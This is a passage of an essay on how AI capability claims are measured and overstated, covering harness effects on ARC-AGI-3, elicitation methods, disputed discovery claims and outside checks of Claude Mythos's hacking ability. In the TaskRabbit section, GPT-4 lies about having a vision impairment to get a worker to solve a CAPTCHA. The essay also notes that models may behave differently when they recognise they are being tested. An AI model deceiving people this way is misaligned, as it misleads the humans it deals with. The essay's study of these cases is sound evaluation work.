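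| Type of conclusion | Example | How quickly it tends to age |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, rankings and claims that AI can or can't do something | GPT-3.5 solved 82% of a set of school mathematics problems | Quickly, sometimes with the next release |
| How a product behaves | ChatGPT's voice mode runs on an old model | Whenever the company changes the product |
| Types of error and their causes | Models overlook that the car has to be at the car wash | Unpredictably, because a pattern can persist while scores improve |
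| Effects on people and institutions | People expect AI to find the same problems hard as humans do | Often slowly |

Nobody has tested whether these categories predict when a finding will become outdated, but there are good examples of findings that do so quickly and findings that last. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, so a single release could overturn a claim about whether AI is good enough for some clinical task. Dreyfuss and Raux's finding about how people judge AI, by contrast, is still informative.

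The Oxford study's figures for how often GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ led people to wrong answers are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. Its finding that much of the trouble came from how people asked their questions should last longer, because people can still give a more knowledgeable model an incomplete description of their symptoms. That could change if newer models got better at asking for the missing details, but finding out would take another study with real users.

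## How much does a result depend on the prompt, the settings and the tools?

The audit in *Frontier Lag* could measure how far a study's model was behind the frontier, but not how much a poor setup had lowered that model's performance. Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary the setup can measure that. The effects they find range from almost nothing to most of the score.

### Wording and format

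Trivial changes to a prompt used to have very large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of test questions, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between a question and its answer. The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points for one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, though the typical gap was much smaller.

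Later work suggests that scoring rules caused part of this apparent sensitivity to prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on several models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, using 12 prompt templates. Much of the sensitivity disappeared when a second language model judged whether each answer was right in substance. A script that accepts only "B" may mark "The answer is B" as wrong, so a new template can lower a score without making the model worse at the task.

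Wording still matters for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers describe testing 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped well with real technical faults such as timeouts, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take different actions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The researchers call these findings preliminary and don't quantify the effect of wording alone. Newer models seem less sensitive to formatting on exam-style questions, but we can't conclude that the problem has gone away.

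A prompt can also change how a model approaches a task, beyond just rewording the request. In the car wash tests, the STAR instructions did this and took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from no correct answers to 17 out of 20. A hint in the prompt goes further because it gives the model part of the solution, which became an issue when testers gave hints to small models in security tests.

### Random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) ran small open models with 20 different seeds on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest. Changing only the seed could move one model's score by as much as 15 percentage points, a difference of only four or five problems. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the paper also found that sampling settings, prompt format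 and even hardware can change which model ranks first.

Seeds are the easiest part of a configuration to deal with, because averaging over many runs removes most of their effect. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, point out that repeated runs can also show whether an agent always fails the same tasks, in which case its developers know what to fix or avoid.

### How two settings tripled a score

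The best-documented recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It tests models on simple two-dimensional games they haven't seen before, without explaining the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions a model needs for each level with the median among people who completed that level.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of just 7.8%, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company read through the model's attempts and found two causes in the harness:

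- After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.
- Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, so the model also lost track of what it had done.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises older material when the record gets too long. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Both model scores come from the same model on the same games, so the difference between them directly measures an elicitation gap, though it doesn't show how much each setting contributed. Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% would exaggerate the gap, because official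 scores come from a different set of games.

OpenAI wanted a better score. ARC Prize responded that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. But even a shared harness involves choices that may suit some models better than others. The main dispute, according to The Decoder, was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked useful features. By then, ARC Prize had also revised its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information from one move to the next, according to a software note reproduced in its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

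### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

By September 2026, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI's own version had. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs on games that aren't public:

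| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% as a headline result. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scores 62.7% in the benchmark's own software, or harness. Both numbers are genuine, but the 99.9% is not comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both the model and the harness changed. On the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

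The same pattern appeared in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It reached that score with the Provider Adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the Standard harness.

The model scored 70.3% with the same minimal interface as its competitors, where it had to decide for itself what to write down, and 100% with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The second score is more relevant to a company that plans to run the model through OpenAI's own software. It is a real result, because the adapter uses general features and supplies no solutions to the games.

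A ranking of models should use the same harness for all of them or give each its own adapter. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing that figure with Astra's 100%, which comes from a different setup, would wrongly put Astra ahead on the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even wider gap between its two scores, 97.5% and 49.8%.

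Neither score is strong evidence of how a model performs outside the games. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants.

### Reasoning effort, budget and tools

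The table for GPT-6 Astra also shows that the effect of one setting can depend on another. On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the score by 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other, and ARC Prize gives no margin of error, so even those differences may be noise. A plausible explanation is that a model that retains its earlier reasoning doesn't need to repeat as much of it. It is less clear why low effort scored lower than no reasoning on the Standard harness.

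Reasoning effort can also affect which model ranks first. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort but ties with its competitors one level lower.

On ARC-AGI-3, the runs without reasoning were the most expensive in both columns, probably because the model needed more moves. This matters because evaluators often limit the cost of a run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and that unfinished tasks count as incorrect. All 12 of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than that. Claude Opus 4.8 had also gone over the limit on the 55 non-public games, and ARC Prize said it would introduce a fixed maximum for each game. Cost limits are reasonable, but a model that scores low under one might have solved more tasks with a larger budget.

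An older result shows the effect of tools most clearly. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), OpenAI reported that o4-mini solved 92.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics contest without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code. Access to code removed more than nine-tenths of the errors, although the score could rise only a little because it was already high. OpenAI warned readers not to compare the second figure with the scores of models that had no tools.

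GPT-6 Astra used such access more inventively. In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, it could write and run its own programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline could not run code and had no scratch pad, so comparing them with Astra in PRO-LONG would be unfair to them.

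### Can many small handicaps add up?

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how handicaps might combine, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's average score of 80.8% over 25 trials and multiply it by several fractions, each representing the share of the score left after one handicap, such as less reasoning or a weaker harness. The result is 9.9%, about 12% of the original score.

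That fall is not a measured elicitation gap. Most of the fractions are estimates, which Gringras and Salahshoor derived from public comparisons or interpolated between them, and four of the steps also switch to a different model:

| Step | Share of the score kept | Change of model in the same step | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 | 72.7% |
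| Tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% |
| Harness | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 23.4% |
| All other steps | about 0.42 | None | 9.9% |

The chain begins with a model from 2026 and ends with one from 2024, so some of the loss comes from the later model being more capable. The "tools" step is especially hard to interpret because it compares two models in the same harness, SWE-agent, so it is unclear how much of the 31% loss is related to tools.

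Multiplying the fractions also assumes that each handicap lowers performance by the same proportion, whatever the other handicaps are. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that this is a simplification, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that it can be far from true. Going from maximum reasoning to none lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 27.5 points on the Standard harness but by 1.9 points with the Provider Adapter.

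If nine independent handicaps each remove 5% of the remaining performance, 63% of the original is left (0.95⁹). If each removes 10%, only 39% is left. A study could therefore understate a model's ability considerably even if no single choice in it was bad, but nobody has shown that the typical study loses anything close to the illustration's 88%.

### The app and the developer interface

Most people use a model through an app or website, but researchers often use the developer interface (API) because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. The two can give different answers even with the same underlying model, because the app has its own hidden instructions, tools and safety filters.

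A test through the developer interface can make a product look worse than it is. For example, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol without retained reasoning or compaction, which OpenAI says both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex use. Similarly, a test that bypasses an app's safety filters may find mistakes that the app's users would never see.

A short test prompt can also make a product seem to work better than it does. For example, the STAR instructions worked on their own but mostly failed inside InterviewMate's longer prompt.

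To find out how much the interface matters, evaluators can ask the app and the API the same questions and publish every answer. They should test both on the same day, because the company may change the app between tests.

### How evaluators look for a model's best

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Guidelines for capability elicitation* in 2024. In its basic method, evaluators give the model a sensible harness and tools, run it on practice tasks, and read the records of its failures. METR calls some failures spurious, meaning that modest extra work could probably fix them. For example, the model may have called a tool in the wrong format, refused the task, or given up early. The evaluators fix what they can and try again.

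When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3, it found that the model kept losing its own earlier reasoning. Only the records of its play showed this. From the score alone, the model seemed to be bad at puzzle games.

If evaluators keep adjusting a setup until the model passes, the pass may be luck. Suppose a team tries 20 harnesses on the same 30 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 67% on average. If the team publishes only that result, it will appear to have found a much better harness. On 30 new tasks, that harness's expected score would be 50%.

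Apart from getting lucky, a team that studies the same tasks for weeks may write instructions that suit only those tasks, or put part of the solution in the prompt. The usual protection is to develop the setup on one group of tasks and measure the result on another that the team hasn't seen. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) includes this separation.

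ARC-AGI-3 has this separation built in. Developers can practise on the 25 public games, but the official scores come from the 55 others. This is partly why the Provider Adapter's near-perfect scores are convincing. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. That claim needs more caution because it comes from the harness's own maker. Outside teams also normally have access only to the public games, so the two scores may come from different games.

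Elicitation also has to be even-handed. If a company spends a month improving the setup for its own model and runs a competitor's on default settings, part of the difference in scores will come from that extra work. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by giving a model one plain prompt and comparing it with experts who had practice, notes and time. Even a careful setup leaves some uncertainty, because a model may perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

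How hard a tester needs to work to get a model's best performance depends on the claim. A test of what customers get today needs no such effort, but a tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try at least as hard as a determined attacker would. On ARC-AGI-3, these two approaches could have given GPT-6 Astra scores as far apart as 17.5% and 99.9%.

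## How do claims of success come to be overstated?

A tester who works hard to bring out a model's best performance can end up doing part of the task for it. If the published account omits that help, readers credit the model with all of the work. This happened with one of the best-known stories about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Help that the story left out

In a safety test before its release, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Cox quoted a description of the test in Vice that began, "The model messages a TaskRabbit worker to get them to solve a CAPTCHA". That opening is accurate but doesn't mention any researchers.

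The author of *Modern-day Ghost Stories* wondered how an AI that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA had managed to get through a payment system, and found that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already gone back to the evaluators' original report. The evaluators' own log answers the question. In ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the group that ran the test, now called METR, shows who did what:

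| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service | The researchers, in the prompt |
| Providing a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it | The researchers |
| Clicking, typing and describing each web page in text | A researcher, following GPT-4's written commands |
| Writing the job description, choosing a worker and chatting with them | GPT-4 |
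| Asking the worker for more help when another CAPTCHA blocked the login | GPT-4, after a researcher replaced its plan |
| Inventing the vision impairment | GPT-4 |

When a CAPTCHA blocked its login, GPT-4 planned to give the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, although its prompt stated that it couldn't process images. A researcher deleted that step and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and the website then presented another. The second CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test, so GPT-4 never logged in.

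The log therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 thought of hiring a person or could have done so alone. But nobody told it to lie. Before replying, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The false name in the prompt may have encouraged the lie, but the most disturbing part of the story is true, so it would also be wrong to dismiss the whole episode as staged.

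### Answers that already existed

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed this on as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

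The list belongs to Thomas Bloom, who called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) explains that "open" on Bloom's website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers that solved such problems. "Find a solution" can mean looking it up or working it out, and Weil's wording led readers to assume the second. Weil later deleted the post.

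Some of the criticism also went too far. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own", and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting "fuzzier". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references, and it was Weil who presented the results as new. The correction removed a piece of evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems, but it provided almost no evidence that GPT-5 couldn't, and even less about later models.

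### What AI systems did next

Seven months later, an OpenAI model solved one of the best-known Erdős problems of all. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces the events in between and since:

| Date | Claim | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Two amateurs announce the first fully autonomous AI solution, to problem 333 | Within hours, another user found that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper |
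| January 2026 | The same pair solve problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro | Nobody could find an earlier proof, and a second AI tool certified the logic |
| January 2026 | A team led by Google DeepMind tries 700 conjectures listed as open | It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more |
| May 2026 | A DeepMind agent tries 353 open problems | It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem |
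| May 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces ten more advances by its unreleased Astra model | They included solutions to three more Erdős problems |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture Erdős made about it in 1946, but the model found a counterexample using tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, wrote that a human's paper with the same result would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". The result showed that AI could do more than look up old answers, which some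 people might have doubted after Weil's mistake.

The mistake over problem 333 happened even though the people involved knew about this risk. Kevin Barreto, one of the two amateurs, admitted he had "fallen for this twice now" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Problems are often listed as unsolved only because nobody has searched for existing solutions properly. In DeepMind's January project, old solutions outnumbered new ones by more than two to one.

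### What the Erdős record leaves out

The successes are real, but they are hard to turn into a measure of ability. Many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody tried. Epoch AI reports that Bloom estimated AI had solved, by August 2026, only three to five problems as significant and difficult as the 68 he chose for FrontierMath Erdős. The problems also come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, areas that have suited language models better than other mathematics.

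Nobody knows how many attempts failed, except in DeepMind's second project, where nine of 353 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 2.5%. That rate applies only to problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

The human contribution also varies. Barreto and his friend Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier. Price then gave each proposed solution to a fresh chat to check, and repeated the process until something looked workable. These steps don't supply the mathematical idea, but someone who only pasted in the problem might have got nothing. AI companies have disclosed little about their own methods.

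Some claimed solutions may never get a proper check. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people with little mathematical training were posting 100- to 200-page papers that an AI had written and checked, and that no human would ever read. A program can check a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, but a proof can be much longer in Lean. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean translation took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore solve a problem and still fail Epoch AI's test, which accepts only Lean proofs.

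### Was it new, and who found it?

Mathematicians could settle the October 2025 claim by pointing to published papers. A claim of novelty is much harder to check when other scientists know the result but haven't published it.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that its model had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents were looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that normally copy RNA into DNA. In some very large viruses that infect bacteria, they noticed one of these enzymes beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters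 long. Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technology, as an odd pattern of repeats.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Mestre's main question is whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from the team's work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026).

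Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Both accounts of novelty can be true, because the system can be new to the published literature and still familiar to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Two teams searching similar databases can find the same thing independently, so the overlap alone is weak evidence that Claude had learned from Mestre's chats, and no public evidence settles whether it did. Specialists had spent years on these enzymes, which if anything suggests that Claude had picked out something worth studying.

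Anthropic described Claude's autonomy in several ways. According to its announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the lab work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's. The technical report separates two phases. The search ran without human intervention, but in the later analysis, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. The strongest wording fits the first phase much better than the second, and a reader who saw only the announcement couldn't have known there were two phases.

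Biologists also disagreed about whether spotting the pattern counts as a discovery. According to *Media Monitor*, one biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding strange clusters of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. Anthropic's researchers haven't shown that the enzyme is active and don't know what it does for the virus. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the report for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. It is fair to say, on the evidence so far, that Claude noticed an unpublished pattern that may matter.

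Sometimes the dispute is about how different something has to be to count as new. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues reported that an AI model trained on genetic sequences had generated working new viruses that infect bacteria. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, objects that this is like training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. On this view, the viruses may work but still be too similar to the training examples to count as novel.

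### High scores and real work

People may read too much into a benchmark score even when it is correct and the model achieved it without help. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) gives the example of PaLM, a Google language model. A version of PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, compared with 65% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. Yet Chan reports that people generally considered PaLM the worse model for most purposes.

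The overall score did not show where each model was strong. PaLM did better in most subjects, but code-davinci-002 was substantially better at coding and mathematics. It also improved when users let it work through a problem in steps, whereas PaLM often got worse. Someone who mainly wanted historical facts might have been better off with PaLM, but Chan found code-davinci-002 useful for writing research code.

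Training can move benchmark scores and usefulness in opposite directions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, the model did worse on benchmarks, but people preferred its answers.

Many benchmarks don't clearly establish whether a model has even the narrower abilities they are supposed to measure. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarises a review of 445 benchmarks by 42 researchers. Only 16% of the reviewed studies used statistical methods when comparing models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether one model's lead over another is real or due to chance. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define them.

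In one of the review's examples, people credit a model with a doctor's expertise because it scores well on multiple-choice medical questions, although passing exams is only a small part of a doctor's work. Poor benchmarks can also understate ability, as in the review's example of a logic puzzle with a complicated answer format, but a company is more likely to notice and fix a flaw that hurts its own score.

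### What companies choose to announce

A company launching a model usually has many results to choose from. Chan gives several examples from 2024 of how companies chose among them. Although those models are now obsolete, the methods are easy to recognise.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4o had worked through the questions step by step, but the other models in the comparison had not. When GPT-4o was tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4. That is close to a tie, because on an exam with about 16,000 questions, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 0.4 points if the two models' mistakes are independent. OpenAI's caption disclosed GPT-4o's method but obscured that the other models had used a different one.

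When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those from GPT-4's original release a year earlier. By then, OpenAI was offering GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan doesn't think the comparison was unreasonable, because OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores. Chan also found Opus slightly better than GPT-4 in everyday use, so Opus may have been the better model even though the comparison was out of date.

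The GPT-4o announcement also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan suspected that GPT-4o did worse on the missing four but couldn't confirm it. Leaving out results can make one of two equally good models look better. If each benchmark were a coin toss, each model would have a 38% chance of winning at least six out of ten, and its maker could then publish six wins and no losses. Real benchmarks overlap, so their results aren't independent, but leaving out the losses has the same effect.

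Unequal comparisons continued in 2026. According to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra compared the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, achieved in the harness with OpenAI's own memory features, with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

Publishing only the best of many attempts is another kind of selection, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with every extra attempt. Epoch AI's full table shows that GPT-6 Astra solved five problems on FrontierMath Erdős, two of them in every attempt and the other three in half of its attempts or fewer. The five solutions would look much alike in a press release, but the difference would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use the model on a similar problem.

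Launch posts also tend to list what a model "can" do without saying how often it succeeds. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. The same post reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That is a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%, and Astra took about half the time, but it still missed more than a quarter of the available score. The benchmark's tasks took about 40 minutes each and are probably harder than filling out a form, so the score doesn't show how often Astra gets a form wrong.

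Companies can also have a reason to report less ability. Chan describes an OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. With GPT-4, experts scored higher on all five parts of the task and students on three. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests, which called for a much stricter threshold for statistical significance, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the parts belonged together and that their combined effect was significant. This isn't proof that GPT-4 gave meaningful help, because choosing a new analysis after seeing the results is also risky. But the disagreement shows that a reassuring headline can depend on a statistical choice few readers would notice.

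Claims of success can be overstated without dishonesty. Chan points out that it's hard to measure a competitor's model, and that specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct even when the headline is misleading. A large lead on a benchmark is still good evidence that a model is better.

### What a demonstration is for

Developers can fairly reply that a demonstration is meant to show what is possible, not what usually happens. A correct disproof of the unit distance conjecture is valuable however many failed attempts came before it. One real example may also be the first sign of a new kind of ability.

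Safety researchers have another reason to help a model past an obstacle. ARC Evals says it gave GPT-4 small amounts of help because it wanted to explore abilities "just beyond the reach of current models". A test that stopped at the first mistake would not show that a model needed only one hint to complete a dangerous task. That matters because the model's successor may need no hint, and a criminal could supply one in the meantime.

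This defence works only if the audience knows what help the model had and how many attempts it took. It is much weaker if a company uses the demonstration to suggest that customers can rely on the product. ARC Evals changed its method for its next report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Researchers could still step in when a model refused a task, but they no longer helped an agent that got stuck.

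## What did outside checks of Claude Mythos's hacking ability find?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave selected companies and open-source projects access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Some people took the announcement as proof that AI had transformed hacking, and others called it a marketing stunt. Few outsiders could run the model, so much of the early argument relied on tests of other models.

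### Two claims in one

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that Mythos could find and then exploit unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser" if a user told it to. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so readers had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of some withheld reports, so once it releases one of those reports, anyone can confirm that it existed in April and hasn't changed since.

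Carlini and colleagues also disclosed how much searching it took to find one of their best examples, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which cost up to $20,000 in total.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates Anthropic's claim into one about discovery (finding weaknesses in software) and one about exploitation (turning a known weakness into a working attack). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, compares discovery to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design and exploitation to making a tool that opens the lock.

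Anthropic's most striking numbers were about exploitation. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability had concerned them most. Much of the sceptics' evidence was about discovering flaws. It was fair to examine discovery, because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both, but that evidence couldn't refute the claim about exploitation.

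### Recognising a flaw that someone else has found

The most widely cited rebuttal came within two days from AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

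The models did much worse on the second flaw, the one in OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120B worked out the whole problem and Kimi K2 worked out part of it, but the other six models missed the main point. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

These models had a much easier task than Mythos. Anthropic had pointed each copy of Mythos at a file and asked it, in effect, to find a security flaw in the program. AISLE gave the models it tested only the function that contained the flaw, plus some background. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the question about OpenBSD also mentioned the operations where the flaw was. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that open models can find and exploit such flaws on their own.

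A reader, Chase Brower, then found that one of the models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. AISLE repeated this check with more models and published the results on 9 April. Like the car wash questions, this was a paired test. Fort lists six models, each tested three times on each version. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Their overall selectivity was 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, where a perfect score is 1. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right in every run. Three of the models flagged the repaired code every time, so their success on the faulty code doesn't show that they could tell the two versions apart.

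Many people who cited AISLE left out these limits. One forum post was titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, although the models had been shown where to look and most had failed on the second flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that the public discussion often went far beyond what AISLE had tested. It names the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted the research, and adds that Schneier, apparently an adviser to AISLE, cited its work as his main evidence in a video calling Mythos "marketing hype". In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISLE's test can't support that conclusion, because it didn't include Mythos.

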